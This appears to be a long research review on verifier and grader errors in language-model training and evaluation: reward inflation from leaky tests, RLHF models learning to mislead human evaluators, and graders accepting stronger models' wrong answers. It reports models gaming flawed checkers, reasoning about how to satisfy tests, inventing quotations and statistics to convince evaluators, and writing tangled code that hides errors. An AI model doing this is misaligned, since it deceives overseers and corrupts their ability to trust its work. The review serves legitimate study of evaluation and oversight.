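The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On 292 other problems, which Zhang always graded with added tests, the models from the stricter runs scored 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The upper bound on this difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set for a harmless difference.

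This is close to a higher graded score at the same true accuracy, but the 8.37 points are a gap between two groups of runs, not a rise over time, and both groups became more accurate as they trained. The reward was also measured on the training problems and the accuracy on different ones. Only part of the gap is score inflation, because the added tests sometimes reject good code. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned reward but failed the added tests, and found that 47.57% were actually wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%).

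Training does not seem to have taught the model to exploit the gaps in the tests. Programs that failed the added tests made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. Zhang also sampled 16 programs per problem from the model before training. Wrong programs passed in this sample on largely the same problems where they later earned reward (a rank correlation of 0.80), so much of the inflation was present before training began.

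The checker did push training in the wrong direction. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program failed the added tests, so all the positive advantage went to suspect code. But the share of suspect code did not grow, even when Zhang trained two other small models for 800 steps. For one of them, Llama 3.2 1B, the runs were too few to rule out a modest rise.

### Errors that work on many questions

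The word "python" fooled the arithmetic checker on every question, while a gap in one problem's tests can be exploited only on that problem. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested whether this difference matters, using a tiny network of about 100,000 parameters and 64 multiplication problems. Their checker accepted one wrong answer per problem, and they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer without changing the number of errors.

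Before training, about 13% of the network's accepted answers were wrong. When every problem had its own wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97%. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, the share averaged 16% after training, and true accuracy averaged 84%. The ten runs varied too much to show a clear rise, but with larger training steps the share rose in all ten, by an average of 60 percentage points.

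The network uses the same parameters for every problem, so learning to give a certain wrong answer to one problem makes it more likely to give that answer to others. This tendency grows when the checker accepts the answer and shrinks when the checker rejects it. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing an error no longer mattered.

They suggest this could explain why studies of language models disagree, but have not tested it on a language model. The explanation only partly fits the contrast between the arithmetic checker and the leaky tests, because Zhang's wrong programs persisted under conditions where the tiny network would have dropped them.

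A model that has learned an exploit can also return to it quickly. In a coding experiment from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, switching to a complete set of tests cut the rate of exploitation from 40% to 3%. When the flawed tests were restored, the rate took 22 steps to reach 25%, compared with 164 the first time.

### When the score rises and accuracy does not

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when a checker's errors hide a lack of progress. Let q be the graded score and w the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a right answer, true accuracy is p = q(1 − w). Over a short stretch of training,

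change in p = (1 − w) × (change in q) − q × (change in w).

True accuracy stays the same when the two terms are equal and falls when the second is larger. If the graded score rises from 60% to 70% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 33% to 43%, true accuracy stays at about 40%.

They also derive when w grows. Let G, H and N be the average directions in which to move the model's parameters to make right answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers more likely. For a fixed checker and very small training steps, w rises exactly when

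(H − G)·(G − N) + w‖H − G‖² > 0.

The second term is never negative and grows with w if the directions stay the same, so wrong answers tend to reinforce themselves once they pass often. The first term is positive when the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour accepted wrong answers over right ones. It can also be negative, and if it is negative enough, w falls.

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record looks the same whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong, because training uses only the checker's verdicts. To tell the difference, developers need outside information about which answers are correct.

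### Does a larger model exploit the checker more?

A larger model could be either more or less likely to learn to exploit the checker. A more capable model can produce more kinds of answer, so it is more likely to come across a trigger. But it also solves more problems without a trigger, so it has less to gain from one that spoils its answers.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison across model sizes. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini marking each answer against a checklist. Three stronger models also marked the answers, to serve as a reference. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the items for which a model had newly gained credit. At every size, all three reference models rejected about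 39% of these items early in training and roughly 25 percentage points more by the end.

GPT-4o-mini gave all three models similar scores, but the reference models gave the larger ones higher scores. The gap between the two scores was therefore smaller for the larger models, which is the opposite of a bias in their favour. The comparison covers one model family and one subject, and its "true" scores come from other language models.

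*SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents on long tasks, shows a similar pattern. Weak and strong models all did well on the tests they could see, but the weaker ones did much worse on hidden tests. The visible tests therefore overstated the quality of the weaker models' work more, though even the strongest models scored somewhat lower on the hidden tests. The benchmark ranks models by general ability, not by parameter count.

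Other results hint that larger models exploit flawed checkers more. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, larger models trained on flawed tests began to reason explicitly about the tests and how to satisfy them. The main model, with 14 billion parameters, climbed to an 86% pass rate on the flawed tests while its pass rate on the complete tests fell from a peak of 49% to 12%. In the arithmetic experiment, accepting near misses inflated OLMo's score more than the smaller Qwen model's, but the two models come from different developers, so size may not explain the difference. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo, the same errors again slowed, stalled or ruined training.

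Training can matter more than size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of evaluation failures, cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. The review does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models. The effect of the training algorithm also depends on size. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, GRPO limited exploitation far better than its variant DAPO at 2 billion parameters, but the two were about equal at 8 billion.

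The evidence also covers a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and few go above 32 billion parameters. Model family may matter as much as size within that range. In one experiment they cite, researchers first trained six models on examples that included a little cheating. Two Qwen models later exploited the checker heavily, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, did so little or not at all.

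## People grading a model before and after training on human approval

People who grade language models also accept wrong answers, and developers train models on their judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward in training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people grade the same models before and after such training. The models kept the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain any change in the scores.

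### The tasks and the evaluators

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each question had two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. A model built on Llama 2 7B chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. In the other task, a model built on DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

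Wen and colleagues trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one that had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions and one that had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies and pick the better one. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS. This rule had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two humans.

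Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. A correct judgment earned $3 instead of $1.50 on a reading question, and up to $9 on a program. The evaluators did not know whether the model had written an answer before or after training, and none saw the same question twice.

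### How approval rose without accuracy

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three comparisons, but the evaluators accepted more answers after training and made more mistakes.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, QuALITY verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
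| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The FPR figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase cannot come from a change in which questions the model got wrong.

The first two columns also reveal where the extra approval came from. Evaluators err by accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones. If true accuracy stays the same, then, as a share of all answers,

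change in accepted wrong answers = (change in approval + change in error rate) / 2.

For programs, this gives about 14.3 points, the entire rise in approval. With the Chatbot Arena reward, it gives 8.4 of the 9.4 points. With the QuALITY reward, accepted wrong answers rose by 10.8 points while accepted right answers fell by 4.8. The evaluators in that comparison ended up misjudging more than half of the answers, which is worse than random guessing.

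The error rate rose for most evaluators, so a few gullible ones do not explain the result. It rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading comparisons and for 90% in the programming one, although ten programmers are a small sample. Evaluators also put in no less effort after the model was trained. In the reading comparisons they used the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the model, and in the programming one they spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540).

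### What the wrong answers looked like after training

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. In one answer about the economics of open-access journals, it made up quotations full of statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing. It also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong choice. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then drifted into defending the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its reasoning errors were subtler.

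After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators then had to rely on their own tests, all of which the wrong programs often passed. In one case, the evaluator approved the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests, but rejected the earlier model's program, which passed 58.3%. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

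People often judge quality by these features. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that human evaluators of language models relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which can hide factual errors.

### Training on correctness instead

The large rise in FPR depends on what training rewards. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness, accuracy went up, approval rose only slightly or even fell, and FPR increased much less than under the flawed rewards. Because training had rewarded only the reading model's choice of answer, its arguments were often unconvincing, and many evaluators marked themselves as unsure.

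Rewarding correctness can still make answers harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model to solve grade-school mathematics problems correctly. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Their lower accuracy could come from rejecting correct solutions as well as accepting wrong ones, so it does not necessarily raise the model's score.

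Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model to write wrong solutions that would convince a verifier trained with about a thousandth as much computing power. In a pilot study that they describe as potentially flawed, people found these solutions harder to judge as training went on, although the training used no human judgments. This supports the idea that a model can learn to fool people by learning to fool another model that stands in for them. When the model was trained to write correct solutions, the same method made them easier for people to judge, but somewhat less accurate than training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids that loss of accuracy by having a second model rewrite finished solutions in a checkable form, but it does not test the rewritten solutions on people.

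### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that flaws in the training code caused much of the effect. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but they object that Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard when it gave the reading model little chance to learn anything else.

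The code cut each story to about 480 tokens before giving it to the model. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could not distinguish supported arguments from invented ones. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The wrong answers were therefore mostly guesses with made-up support, rather than cases where the model had the right answer but argued for the wrong one.

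For the Chatbot Arena reward only, they then gave the full story to both models, switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance. They report no "reward hacking" in that run, which they define as reward going up while accuracy goes down. That definition excludes score inflation in which reward rises while accuracy stays flat.

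According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that it had limited the information on purpose, because real evaluators cannot read everything either. The critics answer that the paper never mentions this choice.

The critique does not overturn the human verdicts, since the evaluators had the passage and still accepted more wrong answers after training. But the experiment is a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF inflates scores, because the reading model had almost no way to earn more reward except persuasion. Chandna and colleagues did not have people grade their corrected model, so it is still unknown whether its remaining mistakes were harder to spot.

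Their case is weaker for programs, because most of the problem descriptions were complete. The experiment's code cut off about a third of them and capped programs at 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The reward for programs had a different weakness, since a program could earn it by passing two easy tests, and models can sometimes learn to exploit checker errors of that kind.

### Longer checks with outside sources

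Three minutes is a short time to check an argument about a 5,000-token passage, and real-world evaluators can look things up. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave people more time and internet access. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants stated their initial confidence, read an answer from GPT-4, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using AI. Participants knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

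Participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after reading them, and even more confident after doing the research. The increase was smaller than for right answers, so the research helped them somewhat in telling the two apart. But they got 73–74% of the questions right, about the same as the 75% they would have got by accepting every GPT-4 answer without checking.

Their written explanations suggest why. Many took finding no contrary evidence as support for GPT-4's answer, and one leaned towards its answer because AI is right "more often than not". Half of the participants received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but these did not improve their accuracy. Experts thought that only 39% of the questions written for GPT-4's wrong answers would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

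Other kinds of help have had mixed results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), when an AI was wrong, people checking facts did worse if they saw its verdict and reasoning than they did unaided. Showing them only search results neither helped nor hurt. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), judges of mathematical proofs received a model-written summary of possible problems that deliberately left out a verdict. They reported finding errors faster and more accurately, and did not agree with the model more often than before. Leaving out the verdict may reduce the temptation to defer to the model, but these judges also had far more expertise than Recchia's participants.

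Even experts have trouble judging some kinds of error. Graders of research-level proofs in *IMProofBench* (2025) agreed with each other 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was wrong.

### How trust in a model changes the verdict

An evaluator who trusts one model more than another can score it higher even if the two models' answers are identical. Suppose the evaluator notices an oddity in an answer, of a kind four times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. By Bayes' rule, this divides the odds that the answer is right by four. If the evaluator initially trusted the model to be right 60% of the time, the probability that the answer is right falls to 27%, and the evaluator rejects it. If the initial trust was 90%, the probability falls only to 69%, and the evaluator accepts the same answer.

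Grading a more trusted model more leniently is reasonable when the trust reflects a real difference in accuracy. If a small and a large model are equally accurate but the large one has a better reputation, this leniency raises the large one's FPR. It also raises its TPR, because graders accept more of the correct answers they have doubts about. Wen and colleagues prevented this by hiding which version had written each answer. Recchia and colleagues did not vary how much participants trusted GPT-4, so their experiment cannot measure the size of the effect.

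*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) gives more direct evidence. Participants tried to detect lies and could switch to an AI's guess, which they did more often when they expected the AI to be more accurate. Paying people for accuracy can weaken this deference. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), the AI's advice was usually wrong, and people with access to it were correct 27.5% of the time, compared with 75.9% for people without it. When the experimenters paid for accuracy, participants asked for advice less and answered more accurately.

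People can also trust a good system too little. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) measured lie detection on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An accurate model scored 0.90 alone, but people using its advice scored only 0.76. People advised by a poor model scored 0.57, about the same as that model alone. Participants partly followed both models, so the better model's advice helped them more, but they didn't get its full benefit. An evaluator who distrusts a strong model in this way could reject many of its right answers and lower its score.

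### Larger and newer models

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues studied larger and more instructable models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. According to Universitat Politècnica de València's news release on the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, newer models improved mainly on hard tasks and still failed on some easy ones. They were also much more likely to give a wrong answer where an older model would have avoided answering. People often accepted wrong answers to questions they recognised as hard, even though they could say they were not sure.

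A model's score can rise just because it gives wrong answers to questions it would previously have declined. For example, an older model might get 40% of questions right, decline 40% and get 20% wrong, while a newer one gets 40% right and 60% wrong. If evaluators accept every right answer, no refusals and 30% of either model's wrong answers, the older model scores 46% and the newer one 58%, even though both are right equally often and their wrong answers are equally likely to fool the evaluators. If graded correctly on a benchmark that counts declining as truthful, as TruthfulQA does, the older model would score 80% and the newer one 40%.

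Futurism reports that participants in the *Nature* study misjudged answers between 10% and 40% of the time. That range does not compare small models with large ones, so it does not show whether people also accept a larger share of a bigger model's wrong answers.

Some evidence suggests that a model's size adds little to how convincing its text seems. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people and found no significant difference in how human the texts from six models seemed. Texts from models with 7 billion parameters seemed as human as those from GPT-4o. However, the participants were judging who wrote the texts, and a text that seems human may not seem true.

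Some models are more persuasive than others. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at talking people into right or wrong quiz answers than humans who were paid to do the same. It lowered people's accuracy when it argued for wrong answers. The size of the effect was different for DeepSeek v3, the other model tested, but the two models come from different developers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of model size. Claude also became less persuasive over repeated conversations, while the human persuaders did not. Evaluators who grade many answers from the same model may therefore become harder to convince.

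## Stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch

A model can benefit from a grader's errors without training on its verdicts. If a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot than a weaker one's, the same grader will accept more of them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (*Variation in Verification*, 2025) measured this by having 15 language models solve problems and grade one another's solutions.

### Fifteen models as solvers and graders

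The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. They worked on 2,347 mathematics problems (from grade-school exercises to competition questions), 1,196 college-level knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, and 901 reasoning problems involving logic, short passages or graduate-level science.

Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem, and Zhou and colleagues measured its ability by the share that matched the answer key. They kept eight of the 64 for grading, four right and four wrong where possible. All 15 models then graded these solutions. A grader received the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

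Strong models tend to fail on harder problems than weak ones, so comparing them directly would mix up the kind of mistake with the difficulty of the problem. Zhou and colleagues therefore computed FPR only on problems that all 15 models got wrong at least once. For each of these problems, they drew one wrong solution per model, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results. They computed TPR in the same way from correct solutions.

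In mathematics, the grader Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Its FPR was therefore 32% for the first model and 83% for the second. TPR changed much less, staying above 70% for most pairs of grader and model and rising towards 100% for the strongest models.

The false positive rate (FPR) rose with the graded model's ability in all three subjects and for nearly every grader. It also rose with ability when Zhou and colleagues tested two graders that reason at length before answering, a grader with 235 billion parameters, and two other grading prompts. "Stronger" here means better at solving problems, not necessarily larger. Qwen3-32B, for example, has fewer than half as many parameters as the grader that accepted wrong answers from it.

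### What these rates would do to a score

Suppose both models are right half the time and the grader accepts 95% of right answers from each. The score identity gives

Llama-3.1-8B: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 63.5%

Qwen3-32B: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.83 = 89%.

The stronger model scores 25.5 points higher with the same true accuracy. This is an illustration rather than a result of the paper, because the true positive rate is assumed and the real models are not equally accurate. The two false positive rates are measured.

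This effect shrinks as true accuracy rises. With these rates, the grader inflates the weaker model's score by 13.5 points if that model is right half the time. It inflates the stronger model's score by more than that only if the stronger model's true accuracy is below about 79%. At 90% true accuracy, the stronger model would score 93.8%.

Using the grader as a filter has the opposite effect. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma 2 9B. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the solutions that GPT-4o accepted, the gap shrank to 2.5 points, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's mistakes than of the larger model's.

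### Why coherent mistakes pass

One math problem shows how a grader can catch a weak model's mistake and miss a strong model's. If two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, how likely is the sum to be even? The only even prime is 2, so the sum is even if both pick 2 (1 chance in 36) or both pick odd primes (25 in 36). The answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, including that 2 plus an odd prime is odd. But it still added that case's probability and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, calculated the probability as 13/18 and rejected the solution.

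GPT-4o made a single mistake near the start, where it left out the case in which both people pick 2. The remaining steps followed correctly from there and gave 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the mistake in its own explanation and accepted the answer, although it had solved the same problem correctly when grading Llama.

To see whether this pattern is common, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for three surface errors: self-contradictions, mistakes in basic arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. Stronger models made fewer of these errors. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because GPT-4.1-mini may overlook errors in well-written solutions. A more direct test would take wrong solutions from one model and compare how often graders catch those with surface errors and those without.

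Unit tests also miss more of a strong model's mistakes, even though persuasive arguments have no effect on them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared the original tests of the programming benchmark HumanEval with a larger set used as the ground truth. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and the share of wrong programs accepted (FPR) was 0.97. This is likely because a strong model's wrong programs fail only on unusual inputs, which a short list of tests leaves out.

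Some of the rise in FPR may also come from graders being more lenient with all of a strong model's answers, right or wrong. Iyengar found this with 19 reward models, which give each answer a score instead of marking it right or wrong. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted more wrong math answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from Llama 3.1 8B. Iyengar then set a separate pass mark for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed. Only 9 of the 19 still accepted more wrong answers from the larger model, which is about what chance would produce.

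General leniency could also explain much of what Zhou and colleagues found, even though TPR rose only slightly. Suppose a grader's confidence in right and wrong solutions forms two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the grader accepts any solution above a fixed confidence level. Shifting both curves up by 1.42 would raise FPR from 32% to 83%, but TPR only from 90% to 99.7%, because TPR was already near its maximum. The grader would be just as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but its pass mark would be too low for the stronger model. The graded score is inflated whether the cause is leniency or mistakes that are harder to catch.

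### When a better grader helps

An obvious remedy is to use a grader that is better at solving the problems. Zhou and colleagues tested this using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right solutions a grader accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. Overall, better solvers were better graders, but the benefit depended on the problems' difficulty, measured by the average success rate of all 15 models.

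| Problems | Average success rate | Effect of a more able grader |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10–30% | In mathematics, grading levels off at about 65%; little or no gain in the other subjects |
| Medium | 40–50% | Grading improves steadily (correlation above 0.9) |
| Easy | 80–90% | Grading improves steadily, then sharply once the grader solves about 90% of the problems |

Even the best graders often cannot solve hard problems. Among mathematics problems with a success rate of 20–30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% as graders. Using a somewhat stronger grader to narrow the capability gap therefore helps little if that grader is still often wrong.

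A grader that gets the answer wrong may also reject correct solutions. In one case, GPT-4o calculated a probability as 1/5 and rejected a solution from the much weaker Qwen2.5-3B that gave the correct value, 1/3. In 39.1% of its wrongful rejections on hard problems, GPT-4o made a mistake in its own working. Difficult problems can therefore make scores too high or too low.

Graders did worse than guessing on hard multiple-choice questions in the reasoning set. A grader that picks a wrong option and compares it with the solution rejects every correct solution. With three options, a wrong solution has an even chance of matching the grader's choice, so the grader rejects only half of the wrong solutions, and its balanced accuracy is 25%.

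On the easiest problems, grading well takes more than being able to find the answer. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all the mathematics problems that had a success rate above 90%, but their balanced accuracy as graders differed by about 10 points. The primes example suggests that this is because a grader may know how to solve a problem and still be persuaded by a solution that contains a mistake.

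*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) shows mathematically that working independently would limit a grader's FPR. Suppose a grader reaches its own answer without using the solution it is grading, and accepts the solution only if the answers match. It can then accept a wrong answer only by reaching the same wrong answer itself, so its FPR cannot exceed its own error rate on the problems where the solution is wrong. Such a grader could have an FPR of 83% only if it solved at most 17% of those problems correctly. This limit does not apply to a grader that reads the solution first.

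In one of their alternative prompts, Zhou and colleagues told Qwen2.5-72B to solve each problem before judging the solution. Its false positive rate, the share of wrong solutions it accepted, still rose with the ability of the graded model. But the prompt also contained the solution, so the grader's own answer was not truly independent.

Using a better grader also helps less when the graded model is strong. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as graders and found that they became more similar at detecting errors as the graded model improved. Both graders rejected fewer than half of a strong model's wrong solutions to reasoning problems, and GPT-4o rejected fewer than Qwen2.5-7B did.

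*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a more hopeful result from having three advanced models check their own solutions to difficult, open-ended mathematics problems step by step. According to human annotators, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. A model that approved every step would have agreed with the annotators only on the correct steps, so each model must have rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. The result does not show how many wrong steps the models missed.

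Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined verdicts from eight model graders on 11,015 wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 70B. For a third of these answers, at least six of the eight graders accepted the same wrong answer. Taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen grader, raised the false positive rate from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method cut the false positive rate by a quarter.

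Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyzes a stricter rule, where an answer must pass every check. The wrong answers that survive early checks are disproportionately ones the grader tends to accept, so later checks catch a smaller share of them. In one example, half the answers are wrong at the start and a single check accepts 30% of the wrong ones. After five independent checks, 0.24% of the accepted answers would be wrong. If verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, that figure rises to 4.7%. If the grader always accepts some kinds of mistake, no number of checks will remove them.

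### Graders that resemble the model they grade

Another possible explanation for the difference between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B is that the grader is also a Qwen model. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that graders accept more wrong answers from models whose solutions resemble their own. Graders that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own model family, but slightly fewer from other families.

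Lu and colleagues count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, so their result for models of the same family does not apply directly to this pair. But the two models may still write similar solutions, which could explain some of the 51-point difference in FPR.

Resemblance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. GPT-4o comes from a different developer than the 14 open models, and it too caught far fewer mistakes from the stronger ones. But strong models of any family may write alike, which would make the effects of ability and resemblance hard to separate.

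### Errors in the answer key

Zhou and colleagues counted a solution as wrong if its final answer did not match the answer key. If the key is wrong, a grader that accepts a correct solution appears to have missed a mistake. This affects strong models more because they make fewer real mistakes, so correct solutions marked wrong make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

Suppose the key wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one.

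| True accuracy | Answers really wrong | Right answers marked wrong | Share of marked "errors" that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 1.2% | 3% |
| 95% | 5% | 1.9% | 28% |

A grader that accepts 95% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones would then appear to have a false positive rate of about 50% on the 95% accurate model, well above its real rate but far below 83%. For label errors to explain the whole rise from 32% to 83%, about 81% of the stronger model's answers marked wrong would have to be right.

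Actual error rates in answer keys vary widely. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) inspected 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems that Zhou and colleagues also used. They found 26 badly written questions and one wrong answer in the key. Cleaning up the set reduced the average number of marked errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2, so flaws in the benchmark had caused about 48% of them. That difference of 4.9 errors is 1.6% of the 300 questions, close to the 2% assumed above. In a set of high-school mathematics questions, flaws in the benchmark caused only 5% of the errors.

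Such clean-ups can be incomplete. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found invalid GSM8K questions that an earlier revision had missed. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, both of which Zhou and colleagues used, had carried over into later benchmarks.

For the newest models, faulty answer keys and grading rules can cause nearly all the apparent errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol was marked wrong. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, only 4 of the 152 cases were real mistakes by the model. In one case, a rule-based grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key listed the equivalent expression √6P/18.

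Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid that kind of error in mathematics. If their main checking program did not accept an answer, they tried other string-matching programs and had two language models compare the answer with the key. These extra checks can recognize a correct answer in an unusual form, but they cannot correct a wrong key, because they all rely on that key. On UGPhysics, the one public-source benchmark in the physics audit whose grader included a language model, 18 of the 22 cases still came from faulty questions or keys.

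Using the same problems for every model doesn't solve this either. If a problem's answer key is wrong, all 15 models will probably appear to get it wrong at least once, so it stays in the shared set. Many problems with correct keys drop out because a strong model never gets them wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 problems have wrong keys, and all 15 models make real mistakes on 100 of the others. The shared set then has 120 problems, and the share with wrong keys rises from 2% to 17%. On those 20, most of a strong model's answers that are marked wrong may be right, while a weak model's are more often real mistakes.

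The surface-error count cannot show whether solutions marked wrong are really wrong either, since a correct solution marked wrong would also contain few surface errors. Iyengar's results for code also depend on a key, which is the larger set of tests. Those tests may reject some good programs, as the added tests in Zhang's study did.

Still, wrong answer keys probably explain only part of the rise in FPR. The mistake about the primes was real, and the grader accepted it. Graders also caught a smaller share of mistakes as ability increased across the whole range of models, including weaker ones, whose marked errors should nearly all be real. The size of the effect is least certain for the strongest models, where wrong keys matter most. Measuring it would require re-checking the marked errors that graders accepted, as the physicists did for GPT-5.6-Sol.

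## Judges that side with the better mathematician

When a grader compares two solutions, it may favour the one that seems to come from the better problem-solver. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, found this pattern among eight language models that solved mathematics problems and judged one another's solutions in pairs. When exactly one solution was correct, the graders usually chose it if it came from the stronger model but often missed it if it came from the weaker one.

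### How the verdict depends on which model is right

The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. They solved grade-school word problems from GSM8K, multiple-choice questions from AQUA-RAT and the hardest competition problems from MATH. A grader then received a problem and two solutions, without a reference answer or the models' names. It had to decide whether both solutions were right, both were wrong, only the first was right, or only the second was right. Stephan and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders because graders can favour a solution because of its position.

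On problems with exactly one correct solution, Llama 3.1 70B judged correctly 66% to 78% of the time, depending on the problem set. Its success rate varied much more between pairs of models. The table shows some of its results, with each model's overall accuracy on the problem set in brackets.

| Correct solution from | Wrong solution from | Problem set | Right verdicts | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
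| Qwen 2.5 14B (64.5%) | Gemma 2 2B (7.1%) | MATH | 94.6% | 1,655 |
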